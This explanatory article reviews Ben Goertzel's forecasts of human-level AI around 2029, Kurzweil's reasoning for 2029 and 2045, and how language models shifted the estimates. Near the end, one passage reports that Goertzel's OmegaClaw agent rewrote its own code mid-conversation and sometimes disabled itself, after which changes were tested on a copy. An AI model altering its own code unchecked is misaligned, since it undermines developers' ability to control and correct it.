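# Ben Goertzel's forecasts of human-level AI around 2029 and rapid superintelligence

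## Kurzweil's 2029 date and Goertzel's version of it

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American AI researcher who has forecast for two decades that machines will match human intelligence within years rather than generations, and will go far beyond it soon after. He now gives a date of about 2029, which comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology who proposed it in 1999 and has kept to it since. Goertzel accepts the date but not all of Kurzweil's reasoning. In the past he often gave an earlier date, on the condition that his field got much more money.

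### Goertzel and artificial general intelligence

Goertzel chose mathematics over computer science for his doctorate, which he received from Temple University in 1990, because computer science departments then favoured AI programs that each did one kind of task. He wanted a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and privately called this "real AI".

Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject and needed a title that would not offend everyone else in AI. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and Springer published the book under that name in 2005. Goertzel spread the term, and people often credit him with inventing it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he says that is "not quite" right, because Legg suggested it and a researcher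 named Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

The idea of AGI spread largely through conferences. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. The first full AGI conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008, and there has been one every year since. Many of the researchers who came had kept their work on general intelligence quiet to protect their reputations. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with the AI safety institute MIRI, Goertzel said that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. Klein had turned to organising conferences after struggling to raise the money directly from investors. This does not discredit Goertzel's forecasts, but several of them gave dates that depended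 on funding he was himself seeking.

Goertzel's main project is OpenCog, an open-source design for AGI. It stores knowledge as a network of concepts and the links between them. Each item has one number for how probable it is and another for how much attention the system should give it. Several methods work on this shared store. A reasoning program draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises, an evolutionary program breeds candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, and neural networks find patterns in data. The rebuilt version is called Hyperon. Goertzel also founded and runs SingularityNET, a project for sharing AI over a blockchain so that no single company controls it.

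In *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, a Digital Disruption interview recorded after OpenAI released GPT-5, Goertzel defined AGI informally as the ability to generalise roughly as well as people can. Such a system can make leaps beyond what it has learned and what its programmers have put into it. Human-level AGI has about the general ability of a person, and superintelligence has far more. He also mentioned a mathematical definition, under which general intelligence is the capacity to achieve any computable goal in any computable environment. People do badly by that measure, and Goertzel gives the example that he cannot run a maze in 750 dimensions. Human level is fairly low on that scale, which is one reason he thinks machines will surpass it.

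Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might count as AGI. Goertzel objects that a system could reach that figure by training on all of those jobs. It would be worth a lot of money but might still be unable to do a job outside its training.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's argument starts with the price of computing. In remarks collected on the LifeArchitect site under the title *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that the same money now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939, and that he used this trend in 1999 to predict human-level machines by 2029. An increase of that size over some 85 years is one doubling about every eighteen months. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated a faster current rate of about one doubling a year, and expected it to keep rising because cheaper technology attracts more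 investment.

He then compared this trend with the brain's computing power. He settled on an estimate of 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020, according to a summary of the book on the blog The Economic Realms. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed about ten years sooner.

Kurzweil thought that hardware was necessary but not enough, and that the software would come from studying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that within two decades they would understand all of them in detail. He therefore expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with people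 and with a machine and try to tell which is which, by the end of the 2020s.

On this schedule the hardware is ready about nine years before 2029, so the date depends on the software. Kurzweil's argument about software also has the least arithmetic behind it. The forecasting researchers at AI Impacts object in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he shows software developing "fast" in some sense but doesn't measure its progress in years or compare it with hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time. Capable software did arrive in the 2020s as large language models, but these came from training neural networks on text and owed little to brain scans. Even if human-level AI comes in 2029, Kurzweil will have been largely wrong about how it would be built.

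The year 2045 has a separate derivation. By "Singularity" Kurzweil means a phase in which technology advances so quickly that, to people as they now are, it seems to expand at infinite speed, although the growth rates remain finite. To date it he compared the computing power that the world produces in a year with the power of all living human brains, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations per second, or roughly ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. AI Impacts reconstructed the rest of the sum:

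- In the early 2030s $1,000 buys at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so one year's new machines come to at least 10²⁶, the equal of all humanity.
- By the mid-2040s $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. A trillion dollars then buys 10³⁵, a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil thought the change in the early 2030s would be too small to call the Singularity, but that the change in the mid-2040s would be large enough. AI Impacts saw no clear reason to set the threshold at a billion times humanity's capacity, since something disruptive might well happen when the new machines only equal it.

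The calculation also requires computing to get cheaper much faster than it has so far. In Kurzweil's own data since 1939, the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled every eighteen months on average. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. The top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s is a thousand times higher than the starting figure used here, but starting from there would still require a doubling every seven or eight months.

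Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on hardware prices and also makes no allowance for machines that improve themselves. He does quote the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better one, and he notes that intelligent machines will have access to their own source code. Goertzel expects the step from human level to superintelligence to take far less than sixteen years.

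Kurzweil has kept 2045 as the year of the Singularity, but the increase in intelligence he associates with it has shrunk. In The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (2017), he described the Singularity as the point when people multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In an October 2025 talk, covered by MIT News in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he put the figure at a millionfold. If the two numbers measure the same thing, the smaller one should be reached about ten doublings sooner.

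### The bet, and what would count as human level

Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are much stricter than those of the short chats that often pass for Turing tests. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in each trial. The candidates may invent their life stories. Afterwards, each judge decides whether each candidate is human and ranks all four from least to most human.

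At least two of the three judges must take the computer for a person, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer does both before the end of 2029, and the loser's money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which stays open until the end of 2029, 524 forecasters together gave him an 85% chance of winning.

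In June 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of such forecasts, misread an interview and wrote that Kurzweil had put AGI off to perhaps 2032. In an emailed correction, which Marcus (2024) printed, Kurzweil said that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction, and that AGI still meant AI that can do "any cognitive task an educated human can". He said that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer. Marcus stood by his own prediction that AGI would not come by 2029. Kurzweil was still giving both 2029 and 2045 in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

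Kurzweil has not changed his date, but his definition of human-level AI is looser than his email suggests. In 2005 and again in 2017, he tied human level to the Turing test, and a machine could converse convincingly for two hours without being able to do every task that an educated person can. Goertzel instead defines human-level AI by how well a system handles situations that nobody prepared it for.

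This matters more as the date gets closer. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which organizes Goertzel's conferences, compared the model with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing and noted that the field has no generally accepted one. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to Goertzel's idea, because it requires an agent to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The benchmark's makers warn against treating a full score as proof of AGI.

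### What Goertzel keeps and what he changes

Goertzel thinks a mind can be built without scanning a brain. OpenCog draws on logic, cognitive science and computer science, and does not depend on better brain scanners. He sees software as the main obstacle, because it requires finding the right design and having enough people and computers to build and test it.

Goertzel defended using Kurzweil's curves to date AGI in an interview with Digital Disruption. He argued that more computing power, networking and data lead to more capable systems, which attract attention and funding, and researchers can then test more ideas about AGI. He said he would take Kurzweil's estimate "plus or minus 2 or 3 years", which gives a window from 2026 to 2032. His argument is a sensible account of why progress speeds up, but it doesn't yield a date, because nobody knows how many experiments AGI requires. Since Goertzel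 takes his date from Kurzweil, their 2029 forecasts should count as one estimate, not two.

Goertzel's claim combines a date for human-level AGI, an assumption about the effort that goes into reaching it, and a length of time from human level to superintelligence. Each can be wrong while the others are right. For example, human-level AGI might arrive in 2029 and then take decades to produce anything much cleverer than itself, or it might arrive in 2045 and become superintelligent within months.

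The assumption about effort determines whether the date is a conditional or an unconditional forecast. Suppose a builder tells a family that their house could be ready this June if they hire three more workers, and that at the present pace it will be ready next June. The forecast for this June is conditional, because it applies only if the family hires the workers. The forecast for next June is unconditional, because it is what the builder expects to happen. If the family hires nobody and the house is unfinished this June, the builder has been proved neither right nor wrong about the conditional forecast, since nobody found out whether three more workers would have been enough. If the house is still unfinished after next June, his unconditional forecast was wrong.

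Goertzel has made both conditional and unconditional forecasts. In a 2006 talk, he put the Singularity ten years away if people really tried, while his forecasts for a world without any special effort stayed close to Kurzweil's 2029. A forecaster who always attaches a condition can go a long time without being wrong, so judging a missed conditional date requires checking how much of the money came and how far the work got with it.

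## 2006 to 2020: early dates that depended on funding

Goertzel gave his best-known conditional forecast in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". This put the Singularity as early as 2016, almost three decades before Kurzweil's date. In a 2010 essay, Goertzel explained that the two forecasts did not conflict, because he was guessing how fast things could go if people made a serious effort, while Kurzweil was guessing the most likely date.

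It is less clear when the ten years begin. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Goertzel told the audience that he now had seven years left, which puts the start in 2006. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the talk on its blog, reported that he finished by asking for money and programmers. But if ten years is how long the work takes, the period begins only when the work does, and in 2009 all ten years still remained. On that reading, the predicted date becomes a year later for every year without funding, and the forecast cannot be proved wrong until the work is funded.

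He was more cautious in an academic journal. His response to Kurzweil's book appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007 and was summarised by Proulx (2007). Goertzel thought Kurzweil was too confident and wanted confidence intervals on the dates. He preferred to lay out a range of scenarios, including steady progress, dead ends and several kinds of Singularity. He concluded only that people alive at the time might see AGI.

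### The odds he gave in 2009

Two years later Goertzel put numbers on his own forecast. In a 2009 interview he gave these chances of AGI:

- At the current level of funding, 70% within 20 years (by 2029) and 98% within 30 years (by 2039).
- With generous funding, 80% within 10 years (by 2019). He said that $3 million a year would be enough.

One simplified way to compare the two forecasts is to assume that the chance of success is the same every year until somebody succeeds, although Goertzel did not present his odds this way. With a chance of 6% a year, the probability of failing for 20 years in a row is 0.94²⁰, or about 29%, which is close to the 30% chance of failure in his first forecast. The forecast with generous funding needs about 15% a year, since 0.85¹⁰ is about 20%. His forecasts therefore imply that $3 million a year would make success roughly two and a half times as likely in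 any given year.

However, his 30-year figure was a 98% chance of AGI by 2039, and a constant 6% a year would give only 84%. Reaching 98% requires a yearly chance of about 24% in the 2030s, so he must have expected progress to speed up even without special funding. A rate that triples every decade fits both of his figures for current funding. It gives about a 25% chance of AGI by 2019 and a 50% chance by about 2025, so 2029 was a little later than his middle estimate.

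These odds limit what can be learned from the fact that AGI did not arrive by 2019. Goertzel considered failure by then more likely than not at existing funding, and he left a one-in-five chance of failure even with generous funding. His forecast for 2039 is much riskier, because it leaves only a 2% chance that AGI will still not have arrived.

### What the money was for

Goertzel set out a budget in a blog post, *What would it take to move rapidly* (October 2010). He and colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on the design behind OpenCog, and he wanted to build an "AGI toddler". This would be a robot or virtual-world character that could respond sensibly when someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. Researchers could then teach and study it on the way to human-level AGI.

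The project needed 33 people. Ten would program the AI, five would make the software run well across many machines, and ten would work on robots and virtual worlds. The rest were support staff and managers, including Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. At an average cost of $130,000 per person, the team came to $4.3 million a year, and hardware and an office raised this to $5 million. Goertzel bet that the toddler would take five years, for a total of $25 million, though he allowed for three to eight years. He thought $10 million, or $2 million a year, might be enough with cheaper staff outside the United States, so the budget is in line with the $3 million he had named in 2009.

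He argued that the parts of the design were all very likely to work roughly as expected, and that if they did, the whole system should reach human level. He estimated that about 40% of the system already existed, although commercial projects had largely determined which parts were built first. Several research problems remained, each about as hard as a doctoral thesis, but he believed he could tell which problems of that kind were solvable.

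The argument is weakest where it moves from the parts of the design to the whole. If a design depends on solving ten separate problems, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance of solving all ten is only about 35%. OpenCog also depended on its methods helping one another when they got stuck, and no one could be sure they would before building the system. Goertzel conceded that the book's argument for the whole design was qualitative and that he could be wrong.

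Goertzel had pitched the project to a number of people rich enough to fund it, and many respected it but were not confident it would succeed. An investor who asked a local AI professor would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel thought that an investor who saw the 2029 forecast in Kurzweil's book would start worrying about it around 2025. He concluded that he needed a demonstration striking enough to change people's minds, as Sputnik had done for space flight, but building one quickly would require the funding it was meant to attract.

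### What other AGI researchers thought money would do

Goertzel had already helped to collect evidence on whether funding was the obstacle. In March 2009, he, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference, most of them AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When some respondents asked which Turing test this meant, the researchers steered them towards an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, because a chatbot might pass the shorter test with tricks.

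Goertzel was optimistic even compared with this group. The survey's 50% chance by 2040 works out at about 2% a year, roughly a third of the rate implied by his own 2009 odds, although he was forecasting AGI and the survey question concerned a conversation. AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic than other experts. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that in a poll at a more general AI conference in 2006, 41% of researchers said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

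When the survey asked respondents to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year, their dates moved by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, which money could not speed up. Several expected so much money to slow the field down, because researchers would turn to administration and fundraising. Others pointed to the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded national programme built around one approach. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reported that the experts doubted the value of massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

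This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's claim that money could bring AGI forward by a decade or more. But because of a typing error in the funding question, some respondents read $1 billion where others read $100 billion. Both sums were also far larger than anything Goertzel was asking for. A researcher could think that $100 billion a year would corrupt the field and still believe that $3 million would help one small team a great deal. Several respondents recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches. A strong majority also favoured designs that combine several methods, as OpenCog does. The survey is therefore evidence against the idea that a lack of money was the main thing delaying AGI, but it did not test whether a small grant to OpenCog would have worked.

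Goertzel and colleagues added that the respondents were probably sincere, because they doubted the value of extra funding even though they stood to gain most from it. By the same reasoning, Goertzel's belief in the value of funding deserves less weight, because he was asking for some.

### How the dates moved

OpenCog's 2011 roadmap scheduled full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021. In 2013 Goertzel said it could come by 2025 if the work had funding. He also moved his date for a first convincing prototype from 2020 to 2025.

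A lack of money explains some of this movement. If a job takes ten years and nobody funds it, the finishing date should slip by one year each year. But between 2006 and 2013, Goertzel's funded date slipped by nine years, from 2016 to 2025. His estimate of the time needed had grown from ten years to twelve, even though his team had kept working on a small budget. His goal had also become more modest, from the Singularity he promised in the 2006 talk to human-level AGI. Two extra years is a small change for research of this kind, but a shortage of funds doesn't explain it.

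Towards the end of the decade he attached the funding condition less often. In 2018 his company SingularityNET and another AI company, GoodAI, polled people at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Nearly 40% expected AGI within five to ten years, and 28% within two decades. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) quoted Goertzel as saying that human-level AGI "could very well" arrive within the next decade. That would be by 2028, but he committed himself to very little.

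In about 2019 the podcaster Jim Rutt asked Goertzel for an estimate, and he gave his "stock answer" of five to 30 years, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*. He attached no condition to this range, which runs from about 2024 to 2049. He did not single out Kurzweil's 2029, though the range includes it, and the range ends later than the date by which Goertzel had been 98% sure in 2009. He had either become less certain or was giving a looser answer to a casual question.

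It is hard to find a blog post or talk from the 2010s in which Goertzel explicitly endorses 2029 as his own date. The 2010 essay treats Kurzweil's dates as compatible with his, and the blog post from that October mentions 2029 only as a date that encouraged investors to wait. His 2009 odds suggest that he expected AGI by about 2029 without special funding, but they do not show that he had adopted Kurzweil's date.

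### Whether money was what was missing

In a 2020 interview, Goertzel said the date was missed because the money never came. This is largely true for the start of the decade. In his October 2010 post, he expected to have resources far short of 33 people for five years: a handful of people working full-time for two years, some graduate students at Xiamen University in China, and a little work paid for by his company Novamente.

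An earlier project came closer to meeting the condition. From 1998 to 2001, Goertzel's company Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team, larger than the one he asked for in 2010, working on an early form of the same design. It produced prototypes but no AGI toddler. Goertzel said the work taught his group a good deal, including what not to do, and he told Rutt that Webmind ran out of money when the dotcom boom collapsed. Webmind shows that a team of the right size was not enough on its own, and it is a reason to expect the next attempt to take longer than planned. It does not refute the 2010 plan, because Webmind had three years rather than the five he later budgeted for, used slower computers, and also had to find customers.

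Goertzel offered a way to check his funded plan early. Even if the toddler took seven or eight years, he wrote, there would be dramatic and clearly visible progress within three to five. A backer who saw no progress after three years could have stopped, having spent about $15 million. Nobody ran that test, so the missed dates are weak evidence about whether the plan would have worked. Nor should the untested plan count in Goertzel's favor, since he could have blamed a lack of money just as easily if the design had never been any good.

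Goertzel was raising funds, and his early date was part of the case for investing. A project that might succeed in five or ten years is much easier to sell to investors than one that will take until 2029, and he complained that Kurzweil's date put them off. Someone in that position can sincerely give an early date after years of noticing reasons for hope more than reasons for doubt. Goertzel wrote that he had examined himself for wishful thinking and did not believe it explained his view. He also co-authored a survey that weakened the argument for funding his field, which suggests he was not merely a salesman. But his sincerity does not make the estimate accurate. His fellow AGI researchers, who were best placed to judge it, mostly expected AGI later than he did and thought money would help less.

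Goertzel's defenders can reply that the case for AGI within a few decades never rested on OpenCog. His broader forecast would still come true if another group built AGI first by another method. Goertzel himself told Rutt that all the current software projects, including his own, might be "wrong-headed". He also pointed out that AI researchers in general had been moving their estimates closer to his over the previous ten years.

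This is a good defence of the 2009 odds at current funding and of the later range of five to 30 years, but a much weaker defence of the earlier dates. The 2010 budget paid for a particular team to build a particular design, and the 2011 roadmap was OpenCog's own, so those targets depended on Goertzel being right about how to build AGI as well as how soon it could come.

His technical expectations were less reliable than his general optimism. In the same conversation with Rutt, he predicted that progress with deep neural networks, the many-layered kind behind most recent AI, would slow once the easier work on images, sound and video was done. He expected systems that combine neural networks with logic, as OpenCog does, to be "very big" within three or four years. By 2023 the most capable general AI systems were large language models, which are deep neural networks.

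## 2020 to 2026: language models and the return to 2029

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code after seeing a few examples of the task. In *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI* (2020), Goertzel admired the achievement but called the approach a dead end for AGI.

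His main objection concerned symbol grounding, the ability to connect a general word or rule to particular cases. GPT-3 could write a line of code to reverse any list, but when a tester asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers, it put them in the wrong order. People rarely make that mistake, because they learn what reversing a list means before they learn the code for it. Similarly, GPT-3 was reliable at arithmetic with two-digit numbers but solved only about 20% of problems with four or five digits. A person would get nearly all of these right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether they knew the method. Goertzel took GPT-3's intermediate score as a sign that it had not learned the method.

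He also doubted that bigger models would fix this. Performance had risen linearly while the number of parameters grew exponentially, so each equal gain needed a model several times larger than the last. He accepted that larger models might keep improving at language tasks, but he thought they were already "well past the point of diminishing returns" for understanding. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, looked at the same model and concluded that increasing its size had not run into diminishing returns.

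Gwern's judgment has held up better. Goertzel wrote in 2020 that matching surface patterns "doesn't work for math beyond the most trivial level". According to the AGI Society, by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Goertzel was partly right about how this would happen. He thought serious mathematics needed software that explicitly represents mathematical objects, as the proof checkers that now work alongside language models do.

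The economic effect of language models surprised him too. In 2020 he thought most jobs that depend on language were far beyond GPT-3. In early 2024, in Koetsier's interview *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he said that AI might make 80 to 95% of jobs obsolete without being AGI, because most work repeats what somebody has done before. He had assumed that only AGI could have such a broad effect.

### A shorter estimate

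After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Goertzel still thought it implausible that anyone could upgrade such systems to human-level intelligence. Yet his estimates became much shorter than the five to 30 years he had given around 2019:

- **July 2023:** three to seven years, or 2026 to 2030, on the podcast episode SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023).
- **Early 2024:** three to eight years, or 2027 to 2032, in the interview with Koetsier.
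- **March 2024:** 2029 or 2030 as the likeliest years and 2027 as possible, in a speech at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City.
- **Late 2024:** three to five years, which he said was about the same as Kurzweil's 2029, in TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*.
- **January 2026:** a best guess of 2027 or 2028, from Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*.
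- **Spring 2026:** as soon as 12 to 18 months, though it "could easily be 36-48 months instead", from Goertzel, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. That means 2027 at the earliest, or 2029 to 2030.
- **2026 debate:** 2029, with 2027 or 2032 as plausible errors, in a conversation with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published by Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

Language models shortened Goertzel's estimate, although he did not think they would become AGI. In Panama he cited three reasons for his date, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. These were Kurzweil's projections, the recent progress of language models, which had made the world aware of what AI could do, and his own work on Hyperon. He had told Koetsier that researchers working on other kinds of AI had found it much easier to raise money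 since ChatGPT. He also expected language models to help build AGI by supplying knowledge to early AGI systems and serving as parts of them.

Goertzel called these "three lines of converging evidence", but they offer little independent support for 2029. The first is Kurzweil's forecast. The second shows that AI in general was advancing quickly, but if language models alone could not become AGI, that progress gives little indication of when the missing parts would arrive. The third depends on a design that had already missed its targets. Goertzel added that he could be wrong and that AGI might need a million-qubit quantum computer.

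Still, his dates have stopped slipping. The middle of his range was 2028 in July 2023, and three years later his estimate was 2029. Between 2006 and 2013, his funded date had moved nine years later. A steady date is a good sign because it means progress has roughly kept up with what the forecaster expected. Here it is only a modest sign, since three years is a short time and anyone who relies on Kurzweil's fixed date will also have a steady forecast.

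His 2026 estimates differ by a year or two depending on where he gave them. The 12-to-18-month figure comes from a post inviting executives, researchers and investors to join OpenBGI, his new organisation for building open-source AGI. He also gave an early date while seeking money in 2010, but this time he included the later date as well.

News coverage of the Panama speech made Goertzel sound more confident than he was. Live Science reported that 2029 or 2030 was most likely but put 2027 in its headline. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, explained that even human-level AI would probably not come until 2029 or 2030. The National Pulse's *Artificial Superintelligence Expected by 2027* went further and reported that 2027 had replaced the later dates. Goertzel had given 2027 as the earliest plausible year for human-level AI,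 but that headline presented it as the expected year for superintelligence. His Panama forecast will not be refuted if 2027 ends without AGI.

### "We didn't try hard enough"

In the 2026 debate, Shapira reminded Goertzel of his old talk about reaching AGI in ten years and suggested that he had been about a decade early. Goertzel replied that the talk's title included the words "if we really, really try". Shapira said, "so we didn't try hard enough", and Goertzel agreed that the species certainly hadn't. In his view, the people who controlled the money began to try only when they saw from ChatGPT what AI could do.

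Goertzel remembered the title of his 2006 talk as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years", but in the talk he promised a positive Singularity in ten years, which is a much bigger claim. He has also changed what he means by trying. In 2009 he said that $3 million a year would be enough, and in 2010 he asked for $25 million over five years. If those figures were right, one rich backer could have funded the work without an effort by the whole species. In the debate, trying meant trillion-dollar companies and government policies.

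The spending since 2022 supports a general version of his claim, because AI has advanced very quickly with far more money behind it. But most of that money went to language models, which he had called a dead end, so the boom does little to show that his own design would have worked with more money. If ChatGPT's release counts as the start of really trying, his ten years will end in late 2032, at the late end of his current range.

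Shapira accepted that more effort could have saved a few years, but he asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to reach AGI in 2029. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already reflected how people invest. They put a little money into a new technology until it proves itself, then a lot. This explains well why computing became cheaper at a steady rate. It is less convincing for software, because Kurzweil could not have predicted from the price of computing when somebody would build a program as persuasive as ChatGPT. He might have been able to predict roughly the right decade from the trend, but he would also have needed luck to pick the right year.

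Goertzel also said he had told Kurzweil around 2005 that he agreed with the 2029 date and disagreed only about how fast progress would be afterwards. He may well have said so in private, but he was less definite in public. In 2007 he wanted Kurzweil to attach confidence intervals to his dates, and in 2009 he gave a 70% chance of AGI by 2029 at existing funding levels, which implies a median estimate some years earlier. Around 2019 he gave a range that ran to 2049. His published views were compatible with 2029 for most of that time, but he only began to present it as his own date in the 2020s.

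### What Goertzel thinks language models lack

Goertzel has four main complaints about language models, which he set out in the debate with Shapira. The first is that they do not keep learning. Companies freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, because a neural network that goes on training tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Goertzel believes an AGI must learn and think at the same time, as people do. He blames backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its parameters. His team is developing another method, predictive coding, which he hopes will let a model update itself while in use.

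He also thinks language models have poor memory, both for past events and for what they are doing during a long task. They are bad at checking their reasoning against reality, which is partly why they make things up. He considers them derivative because they produce shallow recombinations of what people have already written.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) gave the general argument behind these complaints. Goertzel described language models as narrow AI whose narrowness is hard to notice because their training covers far more than any one person knows. They can do a vast range of tasks that people have written about, but he argued that they cannot go far beyond those tasks. Humans can, which is why the internet contains so many tasks that nobody knew how to do a century ago.

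He therefore wants to use a language model as one part of a larger system. Logic programs would handle long chains of reasoning, evolutionary programs would supply new ideas, and the language model would supply knowledge to the other parts. He told Koetsier he guessed that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, might make up 20% of the final design.

In 2024 Goertzel hoped to have an early AGI prototype in 2025. In 2026 he told Shapira about OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with symbolic memory like OpenCog's. It remembers its users and its own past actions, and it can rewrite its code during a conversation. Early versions sometimes disabled themselves this way, so the team had the agent test each change on a copy first. Goertzel found it more capable than he had expected but said it was "not an AGI yet".

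### How those criticisms look in December 2026

Goertzel was wrong to suggest that progress was levelling off. In the spring 2026 post about OpenBGI, he wrote that ten times as much training compute now brought only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and that these were not the improvements AGI researchers cared about. He gave no source for the figure. The AGI Society noted that Astra, released that September, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments. This is the kind of generalisation he had said language models lacked.

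The same test offers Goertzel some support on memory, because Astra did much better when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. He pointed out to Shapira that commercial systems already combine language models with memory stores, code interpreters and proof checkers. He was right that language models would need other parts, but the language model is still the main component of these systems, whereas he expected it to be a minor one.

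His complaint about creativity is harder to defend in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The AGI Society counted it as evidence of the capabilities OpenAI was developing. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for generations, so it is hard to describe the proof as a shallow copy of existing work.

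That same September, Goertzel said in Musser's *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The Navier–Stokes proof does not directly contradict him, because a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. But his remark describes only Astra, and a better model already existed when he spoke.

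His case is stronger for ordinary work. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) said in July that models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks. Experiments to measure this include simulated vending machines, and a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin listed the gap between models' performance on clean problems and on messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Astra, released two months later, solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems but scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to the AGI Society.

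The gap matters for Goertzel's date because his goal is an AGI that at least matches people in every major aspect of intelligence, which he proposed calling "human-capable" in his 2023 paper. He expected any such system to be far better than people at many things by the time it caught up with them at the rest. AI in December 2026 is far better than people at many things but has not caught up at the rest. By this standard, a system that solves a Millennium problem is not an AGI if it cannot also do an office worker's job.

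### His predictions for 2026

Goertzel published nine predictions for 2026 in January, and only three of them are specific enough to score fairly:

- **Mathematics:** correct, and too cautious. Goertzel expected AI to contribute to famous unsolved problems, "possibly including progress" on the Clay problems. By September AI had gone beyond progress and solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.
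- **Assistants with long-term memory:** partly correct. He told Shapira that Claude and OpenAI's products could carry some information from one session to the next, but not always reliably. ChatGPT could already draw on earlier conversations before 2026, so this was less of a prediction than it seemed.
- **Human-level AGI:** correct so far. He called it possible in 2026 but not probable, and by early December no system had met his definition.

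The other six concerned art, business data, animation, the running of organisations, robots and translation. Most used phrases such as "real progress" or "substantial steps forward", which could describe almost any year in AI. His prediction that AI art would surprise its own makers has no agreed test.

Goertzel's mathematics prediction deserves the most credit, since he made it more than seven months before the Navier–Stokes solution. But the solution counts against his theory, because it came from the kind of model he had expected to run out of new ideas.

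### Where 2029 stands among other forecasts

Goertzel's dates were far earlier than most twenty years ago, but by late 2026 they were ordinary. Shapira said he had expected AGI around 2050 until a few years earlier, and that Metaculus forecasters had moved from about 2050 to the early 2030s as new versions of ChatGPT came out. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that, by September 2026, Google DeepMind was calling AGI close.

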